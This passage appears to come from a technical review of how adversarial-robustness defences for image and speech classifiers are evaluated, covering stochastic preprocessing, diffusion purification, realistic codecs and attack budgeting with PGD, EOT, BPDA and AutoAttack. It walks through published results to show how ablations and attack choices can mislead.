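Retraining can also reduce the robustness that a transformation provides. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) studies defences that apply random transformations to the input. These transformations usually lower clean accuracy, and designers restore it by fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images. Fine-tuning teaches the classifier to be invariant, meaning that it gives an image the same label with or without the transformation. But if the classifier is perfectly invariant, the transformation never changes the label, so it cannot stop an attack.

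The paper demonstrates this with a problem in one dimension. Each input x is a single number. One class has a normal distribution centred on +1 and the other has one centred on −1, both with variance 1, and the best classifier takes the sign of x. The attacker may move x by up to ε towards the wrong class. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. With ε = 0.5, the undefended classifier has

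clean accuracy = Φ(1) = 84.1%

accuracy under attack = Φ(1 − 0.5) = 69.1%

The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and, in this calculation, variance 1. The classes are now centred on 2 and 0 with variance 2, but the classifier still divides them at 0. It handles one class well and guesses on the other:

clean accuracy = ½ · [ Φ(2/√2) + Φ(0) ] = 71.1%

accuracy under attack = ½ · [ Φ(1.5/√2) + Φ(−0.5/√2) ] = 60.9%

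Fine-tuning moves the dividing point to 1, halfway between the shifted classes. Both are then equally easy, although the noise still blurs them:

clean accuracy = Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%

accuracy under attack = Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8%

Finally, the defender classifies the input many times, with new noise each time, and takes a majority vote. The noise cancels out, so the decision again depends only on the sign of x.

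| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, all inputs | Share of correctly classified inputs that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Noise, original classifier | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Noise, fine-tuned classifier | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Noise, fine-tuned classifier, many votes | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as in the last column, which leaves out inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. By that measure, noise helps at first, but the benefit disappears as fine-tuning and voting make the classifier invariant. They prove that this happens throughout their one-dimensional setting. Over all inputs, noise lowers accuracy under attack, and fine-tuning and voting restore it. Noise appears to protect the original classifier because it has already made the classifier fail on many inputs, which are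 then left out of the measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this "robustness" results from errors.

The example also leaves out one way randomness might help. On a line, the attacker's best move is the same for every draw of the noise, so keeping the draws secret gives no protection. In an image, which has thousands of dimensions, the best perturbation may differ from draw to draw, so secrecy could help.

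Gao and colleagues' experiments on photographs use Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a vote over 500 predictions. One defence they tested was BaRT, which applies a random series of transformations with random settings. The original version chooses from 25 kinds of transformation, and they used up to six. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When nearly every attack succeeds, robust accuracy is near zero whichever way the inputs are counted.

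Gaussian noise gave a similar but weaker result. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a chosen class almost never succeeded against the original classifier, but they became much more effective after fine-tuning. The low success rate before fine-tuning is hard to interpret, because heavy noise may make a classifier difficult to push towards a chosen class even while it mislabels the picture.

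The attacks on BaRT and on noise were computed through the defence, whereas those in *Trans-defense* apparently were not. This may explain why retraining seemed to help in one case and hurt in the other. When the defender retrains, a perturbation made for the original classifier stays the same, but an attacker who computes a new one can exploit whatever the classifier has learned to ignore.

### Fine-tuning the purifier instead

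The same problem arises when researchers give extra training to the denoising stage. Liu and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and fine-tuned the diffusion network on perturbed images. They adjusted each perturbation to raise the classifier's loss on the network's one-step estimate of the clean image. They then replaced the perturbation's values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order, so that it resembled the noise diffusion networks normally receive, and trained the network to recover the original image.

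An increase in robustness after this procedure could come from the particular perturbations chosen, from training on any difficult perturbations, or from additional training alone. The controls help separate these explanations. One version was trained further on clean images with ordinary noise, and another on perturbations chosen to raise the reconstruction error without reference to the classifier. The table gives the results on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for a DDPM purifier, which has random reverse steps, and a DDIM purifier, which has deterministic ones.

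| Purifier | Fine-tuning images | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | No fine-tuning | 85.94 | 47.27 | 69.34 |
| DDPM | Clean | 85.25 | 47.27 | 68.26 |
| DDPM | Perturbed to raise reconstruction error | 86.91 | 46.97 | 70.80 |
| DDPM | Perturbed to mislead the classifier | 85.64 | 51.46 | 70.12 |
| DDIM | No fine-tuning | 88.96 | 43.16 | 67.58 |
| DDIM | Clean | 88.87 | 41.41 | 67.19 |
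| DDIM | Perturbed to raise reconstruction error | 89.36 | 40.92 | 67.68 |
| DDIM | Perturbed to mislead the classifier | 88.18 | 47.85 | 70.61 |

For DDPM under the ℓ∞ attack, additional training on clean images left robust accuracy unchanged at 47.27% (484 images). Training with perturbations that misled the classifier raised it to 51.46% (527 images). Clean accuracy was nearly the same in all three versions, so the 4.19-point gain does not come from better general restoration. Training with perturbations that only raised the reconstruction error gave no benefit, so harder training inputs alone do not explain the gain either.

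The choice of baseline matters more for DDIM, because clean fine-tuning lowered its robust accuracy by 1.75 points. The classifier-guided perturbations therefore gained 4.69 points over the untouched purifier and 6.44 over the version with clean fine-tuning. The 4.69-point gain is what a user gets by adopting the method, while the 6.44-point gain isolates the effect of the perturbations, provided that both versions had the same amount of training. The benefit of guiding perturbations with the classifier is also less certain under the ℓ2 attack, where the DDPM purifier did slightly better with perturbations that ignored the classifier.

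The purifier was fine-tuned on one classifier's errors, so it might have learned to compensate only for that classifier's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues therefore placed it in front of classifiers with other designs, and robustness improved there too. The procedure is still adversarial training, but applied to the purifier instead of the classifier, so the gain comes from the purifier and depends on how it was trained.

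### A frozen classifier or a retrained one

An evaluator comparing variants of a pipeline has to choose whether to retrain the classifier for each one. Either choice is legitimate, but the resulting comparisons measure different things.

| Policy | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use one frozen classifier in every variant | What does this stage add to a classifier already in use? | The classifier may fail on unfamiliar inputs, which exaggerates the value of any stage that makes them familiar |
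| Retrain the classifier for each variant by the same recipe | How good a system can designers build with this stage, and how good without it? | Training may supply the robustness itself, or make the classifier invariant and remove it |
| Test each variant both ways | How much of the gain depends on retraining? | A difference of a point or two may come from chance variation between training runs |

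Bakiskan and colleagues removed parts of their front end one at a time, retrained the decoder and classifier for each version, and adapted the attacks to it. They trained only on clean images, so no version had the advantage of adversarial training. The table shows each version's lowest accuracy under any of their attacks.

| Version of the front end | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack | Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy |
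|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06 | 39.53 | 49% |
| Without thresholding and reduction to signs | 81.68 | 37.95 | 46% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93 | 34.68 | 45% |
| Without selection of the strongest responses | 65.72 | 23.35 | 36% |

Retraining was important in this experiment because, without the selection step, an average of 25 responses per image patch would reach the threshold instead of 2.5. A frozen decoder would not have been trained on codes this dense, and accuracy might have collapsed for that reason alone. Because the decoder and classifier were retrained, the 16-point fall in accuracy is better evidence that selection matters to the design as a whole.

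However, clean accuracy also fell by 14 points in the same version. If robust accuracy had stayed at 49% of clean accuracy, it would have been about 32%. Roughly 7 of the 16 points lost therefore correspond to a general loss of accuracy, and the other 9 to greater vulnerability to attack. This division is approximate, since an attack may not affect the same share of images at every level of clean accuracy.

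The experiment does not show how adding the front end to an already deployed classifier would affect it, but Bakiskan and colleagues never intended that use. An author who claims that a stage works with any existing classifier should not rely on results from retrained ones.

For retraining to be equal, every variant should start from the same weights or from new random ones, see the same images for the same number of epochs, and use the same stopping rule. If one variant trains on attacked images, the others should too, at the same attack strength. *Trans-defense* used an attack strength of 0.15 for training on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for testing, which is reasonable, but a variant trained on weaker attacks would not be comparable. The variant with no defence also needs the extra training, because otherwise comparing against it measures the combined effect of the transformation or denoising stage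 and the training.

### Matching strength and clean accuracy

To compare the strength of two variants fairly, researchers can run both at the same setting, adjust them until their clean accuracies match, or tune each to its own best setting. These methods can give very different results, and a recent study of speech illustrates why a fair comparison often requires more than one of them.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) presents a defence for detectors that distinguish real from synthetic speech. The attacker perturbs a synthetic recording so that the detector accepts it as real. Purification can remove the perturbation, but strong purification also removes the faint traces of synthesis that the detector needs. The system therefore purifies each recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score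 changes. If the change is large, which suggests an attack, the system applies strong purification. Otherwise, it passes the original recording to the detector unaltered.

This gated system differs from ordinary purification at its best setting in two ways, because it has a gate and also purifies more strongly. Kayhan and Yan therefore added a third variant that purifies every recording at the stronger level and differs from the gated system only in lacking the gate. They tested three detectors against three attacks. Of the three systems, the gated one had the lowest error rate under attack in all nine combinations, and the variant that purified everything at the stronger level had the highest.

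Both comparisons are necessary. The comparison at equal strength isolates the gate's effect but overstates its benefit, because the ungated variant has to run at a level that is not best for it. The comparison against the best uniform level shows how much a user would gain from the gate. On separate test recordings, the sum of the clean error rate and the average error rate under attack fell from 12.56% to 5.61%, from 11.26% to 5.18% and from 29.69% to 21.65% for the three detectors.

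Stronger purification can raise the error rate under attack even if it removes the perturbation, because it distorts genuine speech and the equal error rate is calculated from genuine recordings as well as attacked ones. A higher error rate therefore does not show that more of the perturbation remains. The gate avoids most of this distortion by leaving genuine speech alone.

The gated system also had more settings to tune. Uniform purification has only its level, while the gated system has two levels and a threshold. The researchers searched 15 values for each level and 251 for the threshold, or more than 56,000 combinations. They ran the three-way comparison on the same recordings they used for tuning, which favours the system with more settings. Results on separate recordings suggest that overfitting does not explain all of the gated system's advantage, but those tests did not include the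 ungated variant at the stronger level.

The attackers in these comparisons did not take the defence into account. In a smaller test with 120 synthetic and 120 genuine recordings, the attacker accounted for both the purifier and the gate, and the gated system still did better than uniform purification on both detectors tested. On one detector, however, rounding the audio samples to fewer levels did better than either, with a combined error of 20% compared with 25% for the gated system.

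For image defences, the simplest way to handle strength is to run each variant at several settings and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the conclusion does not depend on the setting. If the curves cross, the author should state which level of clean accuracy the claim refers to. If a single setting is used, the evaluator should choose it on images not used in the final test, and try a similar number of settings for each variant. As the Gaussian example shows, reporting robust accuracy only on images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack does not solve the problem, because a variant can score higher by misclassifying difficult images, which are then excluded.

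### Parameters, inference cost and votes

Larger networks can be more robust for reasons unrelated to the design under study. Liu and colleagues' DDPM purifier is mathematically equivalent to DiffPure's but uses a smaller network. Under the same ℓ∞ attack, robust accuracy was 47.27% with the smaller purifier and 55.96% with DiffPure. This 8.7-point difference is about twice the gain from their fine-tuning method, so comparing a fine-tuned small purifier with a large one that was not fine-tuned would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning reduces robustness.

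The number of network evaluations a purifier uses per image also matters. Diffusion purifiers can skip intermediate steps to save time, and Liu and colleagues tested the DDPM purifier with 5 to 100 evaluations.

| Network evaluations per image | No fine-tuning, clean / robust | Classifier-guided fine-tuning, clean / robust | Robust gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.51 / 21.78 | 59.96 / 30.27 | 8.49 |
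| 10 | 73.34 / 36.72 | 78.91 / 43.07 | 6.35 |
| 20 | 81.45 / 45.21 | 83.89 / 48.44 | 3.23 |
| 50 | 85.54 / 46.78 | 85.45 / 50.20 | 3.42 |
| 100 | 85.94 / 47.27 | 85.64 / 51.46 | 4.19 |

Fine-tuning helps most when the purifier uses the fewest evaluations. But with 5 evaluations, it also raises clean accuracy by 10 points, so much of the benefit comes from better restoring images that the shortened process had damaged. With 50 or 100 evaluations, clean accuracy hardly changes and the gain is specific to attacked images. The fine-tuned purifier is also slightly more robust with 20 evaluations than the original is with 100, a practical advantage that comparing them at the same number of evaluations would not reveal.

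Using fewer evaluations in a process with random reverse steps reduces randomness and denoising as well as compute. In the earlier table of fine-tuning controls, the DDPM purifier used 100 evaluations and the DDIM purifier used 10, so comparing them mixes the effect of random reverse steps with that of a tenfold difference in compute. Comparisons among versions of the same purifier avoid this problem.

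With a gate, the amount of computation depends on the inputs. Suppose that the number of network evaluations is proportional to the purification level, and take invented levels of 40 for light purification and 200 for strong. If a fraction q of recordings trigger strong purification, the average computation is proportional to 40 + 200q, compared with 200 for purifying everything strongly. The gate therefore saves computation as long as it flags fewer than 80% of recordings. Kayhan and Yan report that their gate flags over 90% of attacked recordings, so an evaluation on attacked inputs alone could overstate how much computation the gate needs in ordinary use.

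Voting is another form of computation that helps only some variants. It can average out the mistakes of a random pipeline, but not those of a deterministic one, which gives the same answer every time. Bakiskan and colleagues averaged the classifier's outputs over 10 draws, which raised both clean accuracy, by up to 5 points, and accuracy under attack. In the Gaussian example, voting raised accuracy under attack from 63.8% to 69.1%, but this was no improvement over having no defence.

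If an evaluation uses voting only for the random variant, that variant's advantage over a deterministic one reflects both randomness and averaging. The evaluator should report the random variant's results with a single draw and with the full vote, and state how many classifications each requires. Where computation matters, the deterministic variant should be allowed the same amount, for example through a larger denoiser.

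The attacker's computation needs similar care, because a defence that takes more computation to run also takes more to attack. Each gradient through Bakiskan and colleagues' front end took 5.4 times as much computing time as one through the adversarially trained classifiers they used for comparison. They gave the attack on their own defence 800 gradient calculations and the attacks on the others up to 5,000, so the computing time was roughly equal. Equal time does not guarantee equally effective attacks, so they also increased the number of steps, noise draws and restarts separately. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points, from 39.53% to 38.93%, which suggests that computing time was not what limited this attack.

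## Attacking each variant with an attack made for it

An attack that works well on one variant may be almost useless on another. If an evaluator runs the same attack on all of them, the variant that happens to obstruct it looks the most robust, and the ablation credits whichever stage caused the obstruction. Let R(v) be the accuracy of variant v under the strongest attack that the threat model allows. An actual attack a then gives

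measured accuracy = R(v) + shortfall(a, v)

The shortfall is the share of images that the strongest attack would break and attack a does not. It is never negative, which is why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. For two variants, however,

measured difference = R(v₁) − R(v₂) + shortfall(a, v₁) − shortfall(a, v₂)

The difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference, because each bound can exceed its true value by a different amount. The same is true of an interaction, which is calculated from four upper bounds.

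PGD falls short by different amounts because the stages affect gradients differently. It can usually compute gradients through a learned denoiser without modification. It gets no useful gradient from rounding or pixel replacement, and random noise gives it a different gradient at every step. Some networks are differentiable in principle but have gradients that don't help the attack.

### A ranking that depends on the attack

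Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested image codecs as defences for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, mainly to find out whether a codec protects better when its output is realistic, meaning that the reconstructed images, taken together, statistically resemble natural photographs. Where a realistic codec could not store the original detail, it adds plausible detail, such as leaf texture that looks right but differs from the original leaves.

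One of their comparisons is between Hyperprior, a codec optimised for closeness to the original image, and HiFiC, whose training also rewards realism. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier behind each codec at a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Hyperprior (low realism) | HiFiC (high realism) | Apparent effect of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73 | 61.53 | −17.20 |
| PGD on the bare classifier | 48.76 | 59.52 | +10.76 |
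| White-box PGD through the codec | 78.84 | 11.83 | −67.01 |
| BPDA with the identity as stand-in | 10.94 | 44.65 | +33.71 |
| BPDA with a trained stand-in | 0.98 | 24.04 | +23.06 |
| Distorting the codec's output | 78.82 | 59.20 | −19.62 |
| Strongest attack on each codec | 0.98 | 11.83 | +10.85 |

The identity stand-in treats the codec on the backward pass as if it left the image unchanged. The trained stand-in is a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained to imitate the codec's output on clean and slightly noisy images. The attack that distorts the output makes the reconstruction differ as much as possible from the input, without using the classifier.

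Under the strongest attack on each codec, realism raises robustness by 11 points. An author who ran only white-box PGD, which many evaluators would regard as the strictest of these tests, would conclude that realism lowers robustness by 67 points. Both comparisons use the same codecs and classifier, so the reversal comes entirely from the attacks.

The Hyperprior column has two warning signs. White-box PGD left accuracy slightly above its level on unattacked images, and it did far worse than perturbations computed on the bare classifier, which a white-box attacker could also have used. Räber and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector. After 400 steps on 5,000 images, accuracy was 78.92% with the real gradient and 79.22% with random directions. At 16/255, random directions left accuracy lower than the real gradient did.

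The 11-point gain is less certain than it looks, because the two codecs faced attacks of different lengths. The U-Net attack that broke Hyperprior ran for 100 steps, but the PGD attack that did best against HiFiC ran for only 10. If a longer attack halved HiFiC's accuracy, the gain from realism would be about 5 points.

The codecs also differ in more than realism. Clean accuracy is 17 points lower with HiFiC than with Hyperprior, so HiFiC evidently discards or changes much more of the picture. Clean accuracy with Hyperprior is within 2 points of that without a codec, and a codec that changes so little may leave most of a perturbation in place, however realistic its output.

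### Adjusting realism within one codec

The codec CRDR allows a cleaner comparison because a single network has an adjustable realism setting. Räber and colleagues attacked it at its lowest and highest settings using white-box PGD with increasing numbers of steps, again on 5,000 images.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Gap at 4/255 | Gap at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 19.86 | 15.80 |
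| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 | 13.92 | 7.74 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 | 12.60 | 6.44 |
| 200 | 7.70 | 19.94 | 12.24 | 5.76 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 11.54 | 4.94 |

At 4/255, a 10-step attack gives a 20-point gap that would be attributed to realism, but more than 8 of those points disappear by 400 steps. At 8/255, about two thirds of the gap disappears. Most of the change occurs between 10 and 50 steps, and most experiments in the paper used 10 steps by default.

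Clean accuracy also differs, at 46.14% for low realism and 62.02% for high realism. This 15.9-point gap is larger than the 11.5-point gap under the 400-step attack. The classifier may simply perform poorly on the artefacts in low-realism images. Robust accuracy is 17% of clean accuracy at low realism and 31% at high realism. If the high-realism setting had kept only 17%, its robust accuracy would have been 10.3% instead of 19.2%. By this rough division, about 9 of the 11.5 points reflect greater resistance to attack and the rest better classification in general.

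Retraining the classifier on low-realism reconstructions would test this further. If retraining closed the gap, the benefit would come from giving the classifier familiar inputs, which does not require realism.

### How far the evidence supports realism

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes these codecs hard to attack and that gradient masking does not explain the effect. CRDR's high-realism setting did better at every budget and attack length they reported, so something that varies with realism helps this classifier, but their case against masking is weaker.

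One of their arguments is that high-realism CRDR's gradients must carry information, because a 400-step attack at 16/255 reduced its accuracy to 1.30%. This result rules out the complete gradient failure seen with Hyperprior, but not partial masking, because an attack with poor gradients can still succeed when the budget is four times as large.

They also plotted how the loss changes around attacked images, since a jagged loss surface makes gradients unreliable. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.054 for the bare classifier, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. By this measure, both CRDR settings make the surface about six times as rough, and higher realism adds no further roughness.

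The results of another of their attacks suggest the opposite. This attack runs the codec at its real setting but takes the gradient from the same codec at a different setting. Against high-realism CRDR at 8/255, the codec's own gradient left accuracy at 24.32%, while the gradient from a much less realistic setting lowered it to 21.18%. For low-realism CRDR, no gradient from another setting lowered accuracy more than the codec's own. In these 10-step attacks, high realism, but not low realism, seems to have masked the gradient slightly. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent.

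Unequal attack lengths also complicate Räber and colleagues' suggestion that the codec's true gradients become less useful on heavily altered images. At 16/255, high-realism CRDR kept 13.93% accuracy under 10 steps of white-box PGD and 7.98% under 100 steps of the U-Net attack. With 100 steps, white-box PGD lowered accuracy to 2.54%, so the difference in length is enough to explain the result.

Results on already robust classifiers give the strongest reason for caution. The researchers placed the CRDR codec, at high quality and high realism, in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Under attack at 4/255, accuracy fell for all 11, by 3.9 to 6.0 points. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 2.7 points, so the codec did more harm under attack. If realistic reconstruction generally removed perturbations, it should have offset some of the loss under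 attack.

Räber and colleagues suggest that the codec may discard features that robust classifiers rely on, or that those classifiers may have become too specialised in PGD noise, but they test neither explanation. Either way, the codec's gain depends heavily on the classifier behind it. The evidence supports the claim that realism helps an ordinary ResNet-50 behind CRDR by about 11 points at 4/255, under the attacks tried so far, but not the broader claim that realism provides robustness in general.

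### An ablation of a gain that disappeared

Sometimes a better attack removes all of a defence's robustness gain, leaving none to attribute to either stage. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defence that randomly replaces 100 pixels with others from a small window around each. An activation map, which estimates where the object is, is used to place most replacements in the background. A wavelet filter then softens both the replacements and the perturbation. Neither stage has parameters learned for removing perturbations, so both count as input transformations.

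The researchers tested the stages separately and together on ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The table combines their ablation results with the undefended accuracies they report elsewhere in the paper. The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary.

| Attack | Neither | Wavelet filter | Pixel replacement | Both | Gain of filter, first / last | Gain of replacement, first / last | Interaction |
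|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.0 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 20.6 / 1.8 | 59.7 / 40.9 | −18.8 |
| Iterative FGSM | 14.1 | 31.2 | 82.4 | 83.7 | 17.1 / 1.3 | 68.3 / 52.5 | −15.8 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 61.1 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 34.8 / 4.0 | 60.0 / 29.2 | −30.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 98.0 | 90.6 / 2.6 | 90.6 / 2.6 | −88.0 |

On these figures, pixel replacement accounts for most of the robustness gain under three of the attacks, and the two stages contribute equally under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The combined results are majority votes over ten runs. Voting cannot help the filter on its own, because it is deterministic, but this difference would hardly change the ranking.

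All the attacks, however, targeted the classifier without the defence. Prakash and colleagues left out PGD, writing that it did not scale well to large images. They also presented their defence's non-differentiability as a strength because it stops an attacker from computing gradients through the defence.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same defence using the developers' code. They ran PGD with BPDA for the pixel replacement and reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% at 4/255. They also made the system predict a class of their choice for 97% of images, counting an attack as successful only if the prediction held in 9 of 10 runs.

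An ordinary classifier also has almost no accuracy under such an attack, so the joint gain is about zero, and any Shapley shares would have to add up to about zero. Athalye and Carlini did not attack the stages separately. One stage alone might have kept a few per cent accuracy, in which case adding the other would have reduced robustness by the same amount. The 2018 ablation still correctly shows which stage disrupts perturbations that ignore the defence, but it does not show which stage protects against an attacker who knows about the defence.

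The same note covers the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, a trained network without randomness. Plain PGD through the whole pipeline reduced its accuracy to 0% too. It would have stalled at the pixel replacement, so an evaluator who used it on both defences might have reported that random pixel changes work and learned denoising does not, when neither gave any protection at that budget.

Athalye and Carlini see little practical use in robustness to an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner originally defined that threat model to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker. Many later papers adopted it as their main test.

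### Fitting the attack to the variant

The gradient needs a different route through each kind of stage, and an evaluator has to choose that route separately for every variant.

| Stage present in the variant | Starting point for the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable and deterministic | PGD through the whole pipeline | Guided denoiser |
| Not differentiable | BPDA for that stage only, with real gradients elsewhere | Pixel replacement |
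| Differentiable, but with uninformative gradients | A trained stand-in, or gradients from a milder version of the stage | Hyperprior, repeated JPEG |
| Random | More steps, EOT, or both | Added noise |

Replacing more of the pipeline than necessary can weaken the attack. Against high-realism CRDR at 4/255, attacking with the codec's own gradient reduced accuracy to 35.88% after 10 steps. Substituting the identity for the codec when computing gradients left accuracy at 56.36% after 10 steps, and substituting the U-Net left it at 47.62% even after 100. Against Hyperprior, however, both substitutes gave far stronger attacks than the true gradient.

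A stand-in that works on one purifier may also fail completely on another. When Räber and colleagues tried the U-Net attack on a diffusion purifier, accuracy on 100 images was 68% without the attack and 69% with it. The identity function is also a poor stand-in for diffusion purifiers, because their output can differ considerably from their input.

Even the exact gradient of the full defence may not give the strongest attack. Some researchers have proposed compressing an image with JPEG many times in succession, and Räber and colleagues tested this with up to 50 rounds at 8/255. Accuracy was 5.50% with one round in both the defence and the attacker's gradient, and 67.92% with 50 rounds in both. When the attacker computed the gradient through a single round and applied the result to the full 50-round defence, accuracy was 7.10%. The other 49 rounds therefore added less than 2 points, and most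 of the apparent gain of more than 62 points came from passing the gradient through 50 successive compressions.

It makes sense, then, to try each variant's best attack on all the other variants. This takes little compute, because the perturbations already exist and only need to be classified again. If a perturbation made for one variant does more damage to a second variant than the second variant's own attack does, that attack needs to be improved.

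Tuning also involves the step size, the loss function and the number of restarts. The evaluator should choose these for each variant using images outside the final test, and should spend similar effort on every variant. Otherwise, the variant whose attack was tuned least will tend to look the most robust.

### Dividing the budget between steps and random draws

Against a random variant, the attacker has to choose between taking more steps and using EOT to average over more draws at each step. Gao and colleagues measure the strength of an attack by the total number of gradients it computes:

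gradient budget = PGD steps × EOT samples per step

With a budget of 1,000 gradients, an attacker can take 1,000 steps with one random draw each, or 100 steps that each average the gradients from ten draws. On a deterministic variant, all ten draws at a step would give the same gradient, so nine tenths of the second attack's budget would be wasted. Using the same number of steps and draws for every variant therefore does not make the attacks equally strong, even though the budgets match.

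Gao and colleagues questioned whether EOT is essential for attacking any random defence, as researchers often assume. They repeated five evaluations that had used EOT to break a defence, taken from Athalye and colleagues and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They set the number of EOT samples to one and adjusted only the number of steps and the step size.

| Defence | Original steps × samples | Original gradients | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
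|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning of activations | 500 × 10 | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| A defence by Xiao and colleagues | 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| A statistical detector by Roth and colleagues | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

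The attacks succeeded almost as often without EOT. In two cases they succeeded at least as often with a tenth of the gradients or fewer. Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages over random draws, because each step uses new random numbers. If the steps are small, the errors in successive gradients largely cancel while their common direction accumulates. In their simplest example, a defence rotates the image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Using 50 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on every image, whether it took 10 steps with five samples each or 50 steps with one sample each.

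If one-sample PGD with smaller steps does as well as an EOT attack, the randomness was contributing very little to robustness, even though the EOT attack's success can give the impression that it was a serious obstacle. Reporting both attacks makes this visible. Fixed-seed evaluation, in which the attack is given the exact random draws, measures the contribution of randomness more directly.

EOT does help when there is enough randomness. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet photographs and tried to make the classifier predict a chosen class. With 1,000 gradients, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images using 100 steps with ten samples each, and on 34.8% using 1,000 steps with one sample each. An evaluator who used only the second attack would credit the 5.5-point difference to the defence.

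No standard number of samples is always enough. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a random defence, reports PGD results with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Going from 5 to 20 samples lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 samples lowered it by 6.3 points, so even 20 may have been too few. If an ablation used 5 samples throughout, about 19 points of the robust accuracy measured for a random variant of this defence at the larger budgets could be due to the weakness of the attack.

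*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found the opposite pattern for transfer attacks that use a purifier as the source model. Five samples were much better than one, but ten added little and took far longer to run. The difference may come from the defences, the type of attack or both.

Neither experiment held the gradient budget constant. The 20-sample attack in *DRIFT* computed four times as many gradients as the 5-sample attack, which might have gained some of the same advantage by taking four times as many steps. An evaluator can test this by fixing the budget for each random variant and trying several ways of dividing it between samples and steps, such as 1, 5, 10 and 20 samples per step, before raising the budget.

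### Convergence and the worst result for each image

Matching budgets is useful only if the budgets are large enough. An author can check this by doubling the number of steps until another doubling changes each variant's accuracy by much less than the difference being explained. CRDR fails this check at 10 steps, since going to 50 lowered high-realism accuracy by 12.8 points and the gap at that stage was 19.9. Going from 200 to 400 steps lowered it by only 0.7 points, much less than the remaining gap of 11.5.

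A flat curve can still be misleading, because PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off early, at a lower loss than a better search would reach. Croce and Hein (2020) reported this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their version, APGD, starts with large steps and halves them whenever progress stalls, restarting from the best point found so far. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD settings on 32 of 43 models. Räber and colleagues list a fixed step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget for their PGD attack, so a different step size might lower the 400-step figures further.

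The loss function can also stall an attack. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model by dividing its outputs by a constant before the attack, which left every prediction unchanged but restored the gradients and made PGD much more effective. A denoiser that makes the classifier more confident could shrink the gradients and so appear to add robustness without removing any perturbation.

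Croce and Hein's alternative loss avoids the problem by using ratios. If z_y is the classifier's raw score for the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores,

loss = −( z_y − highest score among the other classes ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Multiplying all the scores by the same constant leaves the ratio loss unchanged, so the classifier's confidence no longer matters. On one model with a clean accuracy of 93.52%, APGD reduced accuracy to 89.48% with cross-entropy and to 0.00% with a version of the ratio loss that targets particular wrong classes.

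Since different attacks fail on different images, an evaluator should combine them image by image. Let c(i, a) be 1 if the variant classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Over n images,

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ c(i, a)

Accuracy under several attacks combined can be lower than under any one of them. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard collection, combines two forms of APGD with an attack that seeks the smallest successful perturbation and a random search that uses no gradients. On one CIFAR-10 model, the four attacks separately left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, and together they left 18.50%. The random search was the strongest of the four, which is a sign that the model's gradients were unreliable. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference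 exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

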